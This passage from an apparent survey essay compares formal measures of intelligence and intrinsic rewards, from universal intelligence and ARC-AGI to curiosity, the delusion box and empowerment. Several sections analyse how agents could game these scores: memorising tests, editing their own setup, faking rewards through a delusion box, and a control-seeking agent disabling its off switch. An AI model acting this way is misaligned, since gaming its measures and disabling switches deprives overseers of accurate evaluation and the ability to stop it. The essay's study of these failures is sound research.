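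But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards what that agent does and punishes everything else. Any claim that one agent is simply more intelligent than another therefore relies on treating some environments as unimportant. This is harmless when comparing a person with a thermostat. It matters more in a self-improvement loop, where successive versions are similar and an edit may gain a little on some tasks and lose a little on others.

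Giving all environments equal weight does not work either. Hibbard considered a finite collection of environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a high reward after some action, a matching environment gives a low one, and the agent cannot tell from past experience which it is in. An agent that learns can outscore one that acts at random only if the measure gives some environments more weight than others.

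The remaining option is to choose a bias that suits the real world. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because physics is largely numerical, and setting a minimum program length so that a few tiny programs could not dominate the score. In a LessWrong discussion, *modifying universal intelligence measure*, someone suggested updating the weights on data from our universe, and someone else objected that learning about the universe is the agent's job. I think both are right, because the original weights are better for testing whether an agent can learn from scratch, while updated weights would better predict what it could do in our universe.

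### Turning the formula into a target

A designer who wanted an AI to maximise universal intelligence would have to estimate it. Legg and Hutter suggest either generating environment programs at random or running them in order from the shortest. They note that with the second method the tester must reset the agent's memory, or the agent could cheat by learning the order of the tests. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) worked towards a practical test that an examiner could stop at any time, and that would give a more accurate score the longer it ran.

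Resetting the memory would not be enough for a program that can edit its own code, because the program could write the answers into its code. Hibbard points out that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of an agent's score. A large enough table of moves could therefore bring the score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The full table would be impractically large, but a test that used the thousand shortest environments might need only a manageable one. A program that improved its score by adding such a table would be memorising answers, as the puzzle program did.

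If the program could also edit the reference machine, it would not need a table. It could make "1" the program for a game it already plays perfectly, and so score at least 0.5 without learning anything.

Even an AI that maximised the score without cheating could have strange priorities. The score counts success across all computable environments but gives complex ones less weight. Our world is presumably complex, so its weight is minute. An AI could gain more by getting slightly better at a guessing game written in two lines of code than by curing a disease. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

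### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's alternative measures how unlikely a result would have been if nobody had been trying to achieve it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks for two inputs, a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimiser. The score is

optimisation power = −log₂ (probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

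If the system achieves its second favourite of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the result. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is therefore 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. Achieving the favourite scores 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

The measure works for any goal, which is an advantage over a fixed reward, but someone has to supply the goal. If the system can choose its own, it could flip 30 coins, declare the resulting string its goal, and score 30 bits. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed crediting a mind with a goal only if doing so shortens the overall description of what happens. Specifying one particular string as the goal takes about 30 bits, which cancels out the score. This works well for an outside observer, but a self-improvement loop that used the raw score would still need someone to keep the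 preferences fixed.

The probabilities are also a problem, because they depend on how many outcomes are possible. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. If the printer handles numbers of up to ten digits, there are ten billion possibilities and the agent scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same 0 scores 66 bits. An optimiser could double its score by buying the twenty-digit printer, even though its result would be no better.

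Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find by luck, but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the last 1%. But a system maximising bits would still put in the extra effort, because it cannot tell a valuable bit from a useless one.

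The chance that a random guess succeeds is also a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. Another commenter on the post compared two problems: finding the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total, and finding true and false values that satisfy a complicated logical formula. The problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one, in which case both solutions score the same number of bits. Yet the first can be solved by subtraction, whereas no known method solves the second efficiently in general.

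Several people on the thread argued about exhaustive search, which would get a perfect score by trying every option if it had unlimited time. Armstrong answered that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than to an algorithm alone, so a naive search that runs out of time achieves nothing and gets a correspondingly low score. But this makes the score depend on wealth and circumstances as well as on thinking. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Pressing the first would score vastly more.

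That post tried to improve the measure by accounting for how much better one outcome is than another. One version measured everything relative to the worst outcome, but the post shows that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily low. The follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, lists properties that a good measure should have. Among them, the score should stay the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number, be zero if expected utility has not changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and vary continuously.

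These four requirements contradict one another. An action that raises expected utility has a score above zero, and that score must stay the same if all the utilities are multiplied by 0.1, then by 0.01, and so on. But as the multiplier shrinks, the utility of every outcome approaches zero, and at that limit no action can change expected utility, so the score must be zero. The score therefore jumps at the limit, which continuity forbids. Giving up continuity at that single point avoids the contradiction, but the contradiction shows that "how much optimisation", unlike length, has no obvious natural unit.

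Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimisation in a single domain. This definition would exclude both a chess computer and a rich fool with many assistants. But measuring efficiency requires a weight for each resource, and combining results across domains requires a weight for each domain, so the definition still depends on the choices that Legg and Hutter left implicit in the reference machine.

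### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concentrated on efficiency. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued that skill at any fixed task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. For a system that reaches a required level of skill, the core of the definition is roughly

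efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities are amounts of information. Difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave unexplained, and the denominator includes only knowledge and experience relevant to the task. Suppose two systems master a task of difficulty 0.8 equally well, but the first learns it four times as efficiently. The first uses 0.1 units of prior knowledge and 0.3 of experience, so it scores 2. The second uses 0.3 and 1.3, so it scores 0.5.

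The full definition averages this over a chosen set of tasks, each with its own weight. Chollet openly chose tasks that matter to humans rather than a universal set. This is more honest than leaving the choice to a reference machine, but it limits the measure to human-like intelligence. The definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

A system that literally maximised the ratio would have an incentive to forget. Say it has 0.5 units of relevant knowledge and needs another 0.1 of experience to master the task above. It scores 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. If it deletes most of what it knows, leaving 0.1, and then needs 0.2 of experience, it scores 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Its measured intelligence has doubled, even though it now needs twice as much experience to learn the task. Chollet meant the formula for comparing systems, not as a goal for one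 to pursue, so it would be unfair to blame him for this.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, controls prior knowledge and experience instead of measuring them. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. To limit experience, the organisers give very few examples and keep some puzzles secret.

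The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), is closer to Legg and Hutter's environments. It uses small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with humans. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all the games, and the best AI models scored under 1%.

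In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setup is the software between the model and the game. It affects what the model sees and how it can track what it has tried.

Both figures show a huge improvement in eight months, and the same model gained almost thirty points from a change in its setup. One explanation is that the standard setup kept the model from showing its ability. Another is that the people who adapted the setup supplied some of the intelligence. In Chollet's terms, their contribution is prior knowledge and belongs in the denominator. The percentage score doesn't divide by prior knowledge, so it would be 100% under either explanation. One way to distinguish between them would be to test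 the adapted setup on kinds of game its designers had not anticipated, and with other companies' models.

This is a practical example of the reference machine problem, with a much less contrived machine. The ranking of two models of similar ability could depend on which setup the tester used. A self-improvement loop that could edit its own setup would presumably find changes that raised its test score, whether or not they were useful for anything else.

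A test cannot measure further improvement once a system scores 100%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025), which introduced the second version of the ARC-AGI test, reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, and later models have scored far higher. When o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet wrote that we would know artificial general intelligence had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion makes the measure an open-ended contest between AI systems and human puzzle designers. The contest is harder to game than any fixed test, but a self-improving system could not run it without the humans.

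### Chains of designers

Puzzle designers will be little help in ranking machines far more intelligent than they are. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proposes a scale that has no upper limit and does not use rewards. He imagines an AI left alone in an empty room forever, with nothing to do but state true theorems.

Alexander's scale uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω². Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and in general a program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints. Someone could write the programs for 1, 2, 3 and so on by hand forever without reaching ω. To reach it, they have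 to notice the pattern and write a loop that prints all those programs. Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the one before. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid program.

This leads to a theorem about machines that design other machines. Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that everything B believes is true.

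1. A can write a program *P* that prints every ordinal program B knows to be valid.
2. Because A knows that B is right about them, A knows that *P* is valid too.
3. *P* stands for an ordinal larger than any that B knows, so A has the higher score.

By this measure, a designer that completely understands and trusts its creation is more intelligent than that creation. A chain in which each creation designs the next in this way must eventually end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

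I think the theorem limits only systems that insist on fully verifying their successors, as a cautious self-improver might want to. Today's developers cannot prove that the neural networks they train believe only truths, yet they build more capable ones anyway. The agents in the theorem also have unlimited time to think, so a successor that reaches the same theorems a million times faster gets the same score. Alexander himself mentions another loophole, in which two machines each write half of a successor and keep their half secret, so neither knows its whole code.

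A program built to maximise the ordinal score could outscore a far better reasoner by storing one enormous ordinal as a bare fact, with no justification for its validity. The definition requires the fact to be true, but no program can list all the valid ordinal programs and no others, so an automatic evaluator could not reliably check it. The score also depends only on the largest ordinals an agent knows, so, as Alexander notes, a higher-scoring agent need not know everything that a lower-scoring one does.

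### An agent whose goals are unknown

Tests based on rewards or puzzles also fail to measure the intelligence of an agent that has a different goal. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers may be very clever, but a test of accuracy will rate it as stupid. In *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, AI researcher Jessica Taylor compares this to calling a paperclip maximiser unintelligent because it makes so few staples. Taylor suggests scoring agents by how well they tend to achieve instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both become good at harnessing energy. The score is based on what agents tend to achieve because a sound plan can fail through bad luck in one environment and succeed in most others.

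The input is therefore a list of useful intermediate aims, with no final goal. Taylor hopes to work backwards from there. Researchers would first group agents of one design by intelligence, then look for what still differs between agents of equal intelligence. Those differences might be the agents' goals. This could help with something like a mouse brain, which probably contains no explicit list of final goals.

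Taylor presents the definition as rough and points out that it favours some goals over others. An agent in a great hurry will score poorly because it won't stop to gather resources, and one that wants to die as soon as possible will score even worse. Other goals may score unusually well. She imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics but happen to want arrangements of matter that are in fact working quantum computers. These agents would gain enormous computing power without understanding why.

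One commenter objected that an agent has instrumental goals only when there is a later turn to prepare for, whereas it can show intelligence in a single answer to a maths question. Taylor replied that she was more interested in cases where an AI is dangerous because it pursues such goals, and these cases take many turns. That is a fair choice of subject, but it gives her a measure of general effectiveness, which overlaps with intelligence but is not the same. The measure also needs weights for energy, knowledge and security, because these goals can conflict. Either an agent that spends its energy on experiments or one that stores it could rank first, depending on the weights. If survival and reproduction counted for enough, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth, a problem Legg and Hutter warned about in animal intelligence tests.

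An AI told to maximise Taylor's measure would gather energy as an end in itself, whereas a paperclip maximiser would eventually stop gathering energy and make paperclips. The first AI would keep building power stations, and using their electricity for anything except building more of them would lower its score.

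## Curiosity, prediction and control as goals in themselves

Most formal definitions of intelligence need someone to choose tasks, rewards or weights. With an intrinsic reward, the agent computes the reward from its own observations and beliefs, so it needs no outside judge. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes a theoretical agent built around such a reward. The agent has no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its whole world.

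The best-known intrinsic reward functions lead to very different behaviour, depending on whether they reward an agent for predicting correctly, being surprised, learning, compressing its past experience, or having control over what it will observe.

### A blank screen and two coins

Suppose an agent can watch a blank screen, a coin it knows to be fair, or a coin of unknown bias. It starts with a uniform prior for the coin of unknown bias, treating every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

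A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 when it predicts its next observation correctly and 0 when it doesn't. It is always right about a blank screen and right half the time about flips of a fair coin.

An entropy-seeking agent scores each observation by its surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the agent had given it. Log-loss averages the same quantity, but here higher is better. The blank screen therefore scores 0 bits, and the fair coin scores 1 bit per toss for ever.

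An information-seeking agent wants to find out which environment it is in. Its score is

information gain = entropy of its beliefs before the observation − entropy of its beliefs after it

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with a software demonstration of such agents, separates two reasons why an observation can be hard to predict. The agent may be uncertain about which environment it is in, or the environment itself may be noisy. The expected information gain is the entropy of the next observation minus the part due to noise.

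For the fair coin, all of the entropy is noise, so the gain is zero. For the unknown coin, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because heads and tails are equally likely overall. If the agent knew the bias θ, the toss would have a smaller entropy *h*(θ), which averages 0.72 bits over all possible biases. The expected gain is therefore

1 − ∫₀¹ *h*(θ) dθ ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

If the first toss is heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The entropy of that toss is 0.92 bits and the noise still averages 0.72 bits, so the expected gain falls to 0.20 bits.

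| | Prediction seeker: chance of being right | Entropy seeker: bits | Information seeker: bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, any toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown coin, first toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Unknown coin, second toss | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Unknown coin, after very many tosses | 0.75 on average | 0.72 on average | almost 0 |

The prediction seeker should watch the screen. The entropy seeker should watch the fair coin, because a thousand tosses have 1,000 bits of entropy, compared with about 726 for the unknown coin, even though the fair coin can teach it nothing. Only the information seeker has a reason to study the unknown coin. It gains about 4.4 bits of information from the thousand tosses, mostly from the early ones, and would do better to move to something new long before the end.

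### The dark room

The blank screen is a version of the dark-room problem, an objection to theories in which brains work to minimise surprise. If brains did only that, an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starved.

Defenders of these theories, notably the neuroscientist Karl Friston, reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Suppose an animal's body and evolutionary history lead it to expect to be hungry in the dark only 1% of the time, and fed in the light half the time. Being hungry in the dark then carries 6.6 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for being fed in the light. To minimise surprise, the animal has to look for food.

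This is a good reply for animals, but it works by putting the goal into the expectations. An engineer could make an agent seek almost anything by giving the agent a fixed expectation of getting that thing. An AI that could revise all its expectations would eventually learn to expect darkness and then have no reason to leave.

The problem arises only for agents that can influence what they observe. A self-improving system that picked its own training data could get a perfect prediction score by choosing blank pages, but a language model trained to predict a fixed body of text cannot change that text.

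### The noisy television

Entropy seekers, which are agents rewarded for surprise, have the opposite problem. They have no reason to stop watching a television that shows random static, because the static never becomes predictable.

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for errors in its own predictions, so that it would visit parts of the world it did not yet understand. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a modern version in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the score or a signal that the game had ended. Each agent's reward was the error a network made in predicting a simplified description of the next image.

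Curiosity helped agents make progress in video games. Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of two methods for simplifying the image. Another agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Agents tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke and began cycling through background colours.

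Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents did well because game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, so seeking novelty often earns points. This was not true of every game, and in some the curious agents did worse than random play.

The games did not contain an obvious noise trap, so the researchers built one in a nine-room maze with a reward at the far end. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents also trained on curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently. These agents had an outside reward to draw them away from the television, which an agent with only curiosity would lack.

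This problem would remain for agents more intelligent than those of 2018, which were primitive by current standards. Even an ideal agent cannot predict which random channel comes next, so its prediction error, and hence its reward, never falls to zero.

One attempted solution was to predict only the image features that the agent's actions can affect. The agent then ignores a television playing in the background, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails once the agent has the remote control, because the noise then depends on its actions.

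An agent that seeks information gain is not drawn to noise, because the measure subtracts it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that its information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take. Aslanides put entropy-seeking agents and an information-seeking agent in a small simulated maze with a source of noise. The entropy seekers got "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while the information seeker explored normally.

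### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward improvement instead of error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent that stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = length of the history under the old encoding − length under the new encoding

Newton's law of gravity is an example of such progress, because one short formula replaces a great many separate records of falling apples.

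Suppose a screen shows a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Stored as they are, they take up a million bits. When the agent notices the pattern, it can replace them with a very short program and earn almost a million bits of reward. It earns almost nothing from the next million digits, because the same program fits them. It earns nothing from a million random digits, which probably have no shorter encoding. Schmidhuber concludes that a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring.

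This makes the reward a measure of how fast the agent learns, and roboticists have used similar measures. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the Playground Experiment, in which a robot chose the actions that most improved its predictions of the effects of its movements.

Progress is harder to measure reliably than to define. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards in a grid of 900 cells. In one half of the grid, each cell always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, which an agent could learn. In the other half, each cell showed new random pixels on every visit. The table gives the agents' average prediction error in the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

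| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Prediction error above an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error above the true noise | 1.74 |

Predicting mid-grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing. It had spent nearly all its time among the random pictures.

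The simplest version of Schmidhuber's idea, which rewards the fall in error after one training step, did worse than walking at random. Bhaskara and Wang say this is because estimates based on a single observation are unreliable. Training on a random picture also slightly lowers the error on that picture, so noise can look like progress unless the evaluator uses separate data, ideally data the agent cannot access. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will always remain, and rewards only the error above that level. The result is encouraging but comes from one tiny world, where a random walk is a strong baseline because nothing blocks its path.

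Even an accurate measure of compression progress has degenerate optima. It rewards the speed of improvement, so an agent can earn more by starting with a terrible encoding than with a good one. If the reward ignores losses in compression, the agent can damage its encoding, repair it and collect the same reward again. Subtracting the losses would stop this cycle, but the agent could still fill its screen with new, trivial patterns, learn each one, and never study anything else.

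Schmidhuber proposed compression progress to supplement other goals, not replace them all. He writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems set from outside, and recommends built-in curiosity because it should help when outside rewards are rare. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with those problems, and admits that this ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

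### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can alter its own observations through a "delusion box" placed between the world and its senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The program can pass the real observation on or replace it with anything else.

They ask what four types of agent would do once they had explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists.

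- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If the box exists with probability *P*, this is worth at least *P*. Without it, the agent can expect at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is its average reward from honest work. It should use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), or two thirds if *r* is 0.5.
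- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can fake the right observations in three, the box is the better choice as soon as *P* exceeds 1/128.
- A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something completely predictable. It discovers that there is a box long before it can predict the complicated world outside, because learning one general fact takes fewer mistakes than learning every detail.
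- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. The box can show it only the output of a program that it wrote itself, which says nothing new about the world, so the agent will not use the box consistently.

The prediction seeker creates its own equivalent of a dark room by replacing its observations with ones it can predict. Ring and Orseau point out that it is worse off in one respect than the reinforcement learner, which can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them to the world.

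In a second version of their argument, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a perfect supply of fake reward then only has to keep its code intact. In a simplified case, they argue, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The prediction seeker must look at the world to avoid danger, but looking means making prediction errors.

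Hibbard (2012) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these formal arguments by Ring and Orseau are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau avoid the words "theorem" and "proof" for most of their claims. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning version would behave similarly.

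The case against the reinforcement learner is still strong, because the calculation is simple and Aslanides demonstrated the behaviour. In the demonstration, an agent was searching a maze for a source of reward when a tile that would let it modify itself came within its six-step planning range. The agent abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. From then on, it observed maximum reward whatever it did.

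The case for the knowledge seeker is weaker in a noisy world. Ring and Orseau's version tries to maximise the entropy of its observations, which is the same as seeking knowledge only if the world contains no real randomness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that noise distracts this kind of agent. It might refuse the delusion box but then watch random static on a television indefinitely, whereas the information seeker would have reason to avoid both.

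Hibbard instead proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he cares about and believes are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see or hear them. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is not evidence about his own. An agent built this way would have no reason to deceive itself, but its designer has to specify which things in the model matter. Hibbard says this is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. The approach also does not help a designer who has no goal to specify.

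### What information gain leaves open

The information seeker avoids the dark room, the television and, if the reasoning above is right, the delusion box. Its designer still has to choose a model class (the set of environments the agent considers possible) and a prior over those environments.

Suppose the unknown coin alternates between heads and tails. An agent whose model class contains only coins with a fixed bias will conclude that this one is fair, treat the regular sequence as noise and lose interest in it. An agent that also considers short computer programs would notice the pattern after a few tosses. The prior can have a similar effect. An agent that starts out certain that a coin is fair expects to learn nothing by tossing it, even if the coin has heads on both sides.

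Aslanides's maze contained one reward dispenser. One model class assumed a single dispenser in an unknown place, so an information-seeking agent using it would have almost nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser. The other model class treated each tile as a separate unknown, and the agent using it visited every reachable tile and still had something to learn after 200 steps.

The obvious remedy is to include every computable environment, as Orseau and colleagues do, with the same kind of weights as in universal intelligence. The choice of reference machine then matters again, though less in the very long run, because the information seeker keeps testing its beliefs where AIXI might stop. Over any limited lifetime, the weights help determine what it investigates first, and therefore what it discovers. No one can run the ideal agent. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate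 it with answers that eventually become nearly optimal, but no one can tell when they have.

A self-editing agent might also tamper with the score. Information gain is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, but learning can also raise that entropy. If an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and new evidence reduces this to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The information gain is then −0.53 bits, although this may be the most important discovery the agent ever makes. A Bayesian agent still has no reason to avoid evidence, because its *expected* gain is never negative. But an agent that could edit its beliefs directly could get the highest possible score by deleting every hypothesis except one. Language models that train on their own confidence carry the same risk.

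Even if the score is safe from tampering, it does not depend on how important the information is. A yes-or-no question that the agent considers evenly balanced is worth one bit whether it concerns a cure for cancer or the colour of someone's socks. If the agent is unsure whether someone is allergic to a drug, giving that person the drug would raise its score even if it harmed them. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trap would end its learning. It has a similar reason to keep people out of traps only if it still has something to learn from them.

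Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. This is an advantage over an agent that deceives itself. But if a designer wanted knowledge for some other purpose, the agent would not pursue that purpose. It would use what it knows only to learn more.

### Empowerment

Control is another possible goal. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains the reasoning behind it. Many of the drives that help an animal to survive seem to involve being in control of its surroundings, so a measure of control might be a stepping stone to more complex behaviour. Over *n* steps, the formula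 is

empowerment of a situation = max *I*(next *n* actions; observation after *n* steps)

Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later observation provides about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent whose actions do not affect the later observation has zero empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about any of *N* distinguishable results has log₂ *N* bits.

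Suppose an agent in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay where it is. From the middle, it can reach any of five places in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Next to the end wall, it can reach only three, which gives 1.6 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore move away from the wall. A television that changed channel at random, whatever the agent did, would add nothing to its empowerment, but a remote control that reliably selected any of 16 channels would provide 4 bits.

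An agent that maximises empowerment would never have to choose a channel, however. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns what an agent *could* do, and that the choice of actions used to calculate it is separate from how the agent actually behaves. The degenerate optimum is an agent that stays in the state with the most options and acts only to reach a state with more.

Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can observe. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes that a robot may be able to push a box but cannot perceive the effect if its sensors don't detect where the box is. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit with a sensor that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. Choosing the sensor and the number of steps is therefore much like choosing a goal. Calculating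 empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical systems approximate it, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021).

An agent could exploit its sensors too. If it can type 100 characters from a set of 32 on a screen in front of it, it has 500 bits of empowerment over 100 keystrokes. A robot arm that can reach a thousand positions provides only about 10 bits. The delusion box would provide more empowerment than either, since it would let the agent set its entire observation to anything it liked. An agent that sought control over its observations would therefore have a strong reason to use the box, although it would not need to show itself anything in particular.

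Measuring the agent's control over the world instead of over its own observations would make the box less attractive, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from interfering. Suppose an agent can reliably bring about any of 16 results, but there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off first, which leaves the world in a seventeenth state. That chance reduces its empowerment from 4 bits to 2, so it could double its score by disabling the switch.

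## How optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

An agent that disables its off switch to gain empowerment exploits a weakness specific to that reward. Other failures depend very little on what the proxy measures and follow from its error, which is the difference between the proxy and the goal. An error that is usually small can still do a lot of damage if it is occasionally enormous, or if each version of a system passes it on to the next.

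### The best of a thousand

Suppose a loop generates 1,000 candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest score. In the simplest model, which Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional mechanism, the score is the goal plus random noise:

score = goal + noise

Let the goal and the noise each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let them also be independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. If a program scores 4, the goal and the noise are equally likely to be responsible, because they have the same distribution. On average each contributes half, so the program's expected value is 2. More generally, for normal distributions with an average of 0,

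expected goal = score × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average. The program with that score is worth about 2.3. If the designer could have selected on the goal itself, the best program would have been worth about 3.24.

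The winning candidate is worth less than its score, but still far more than the average candidate, which is worth 0. Searching harder continues to help. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

### Rare but enormous errors

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which large errors are very rare. A real scorer may almost always be accurate to within a point or two, but occasionally award a thousand points because of a bug. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed.

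Suppose half the candidates are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are useless, with a goal value of 0. The table shows the chance that a candidate scoring above a given threshold is good, for three kinds of independent error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*), and the power-law error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for *x* ≥ 1.

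| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the threshold, a useless candidate needs an error one point larger than a good candidate does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes harder to get as the threshold rises. An error above 9 is almost 15,000 times as likely as one above 10. With power-law errors, the ratio is only 1.37, and for errors above 99 and above 100 it falls to 1.03. A score of 100 is therefore almost certainly due to a huge error, which a useless candidate is about as likely to have as a good one. With power-law errors, a loop that accepted any score above 2 would do well, but one that searched until it found a score above 100 would pick a good candidate only slightly more than half the time.

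El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stronger selection eventually stops helping. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises at first and then falls back to the average for unselected candidates. They also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than

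√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, a designer can select roughly the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule can be much too strict, because the goal may have a heavy tail too. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the rule's limit was about one candidate in 256, but the harm began only at about one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores predict the goal very well.

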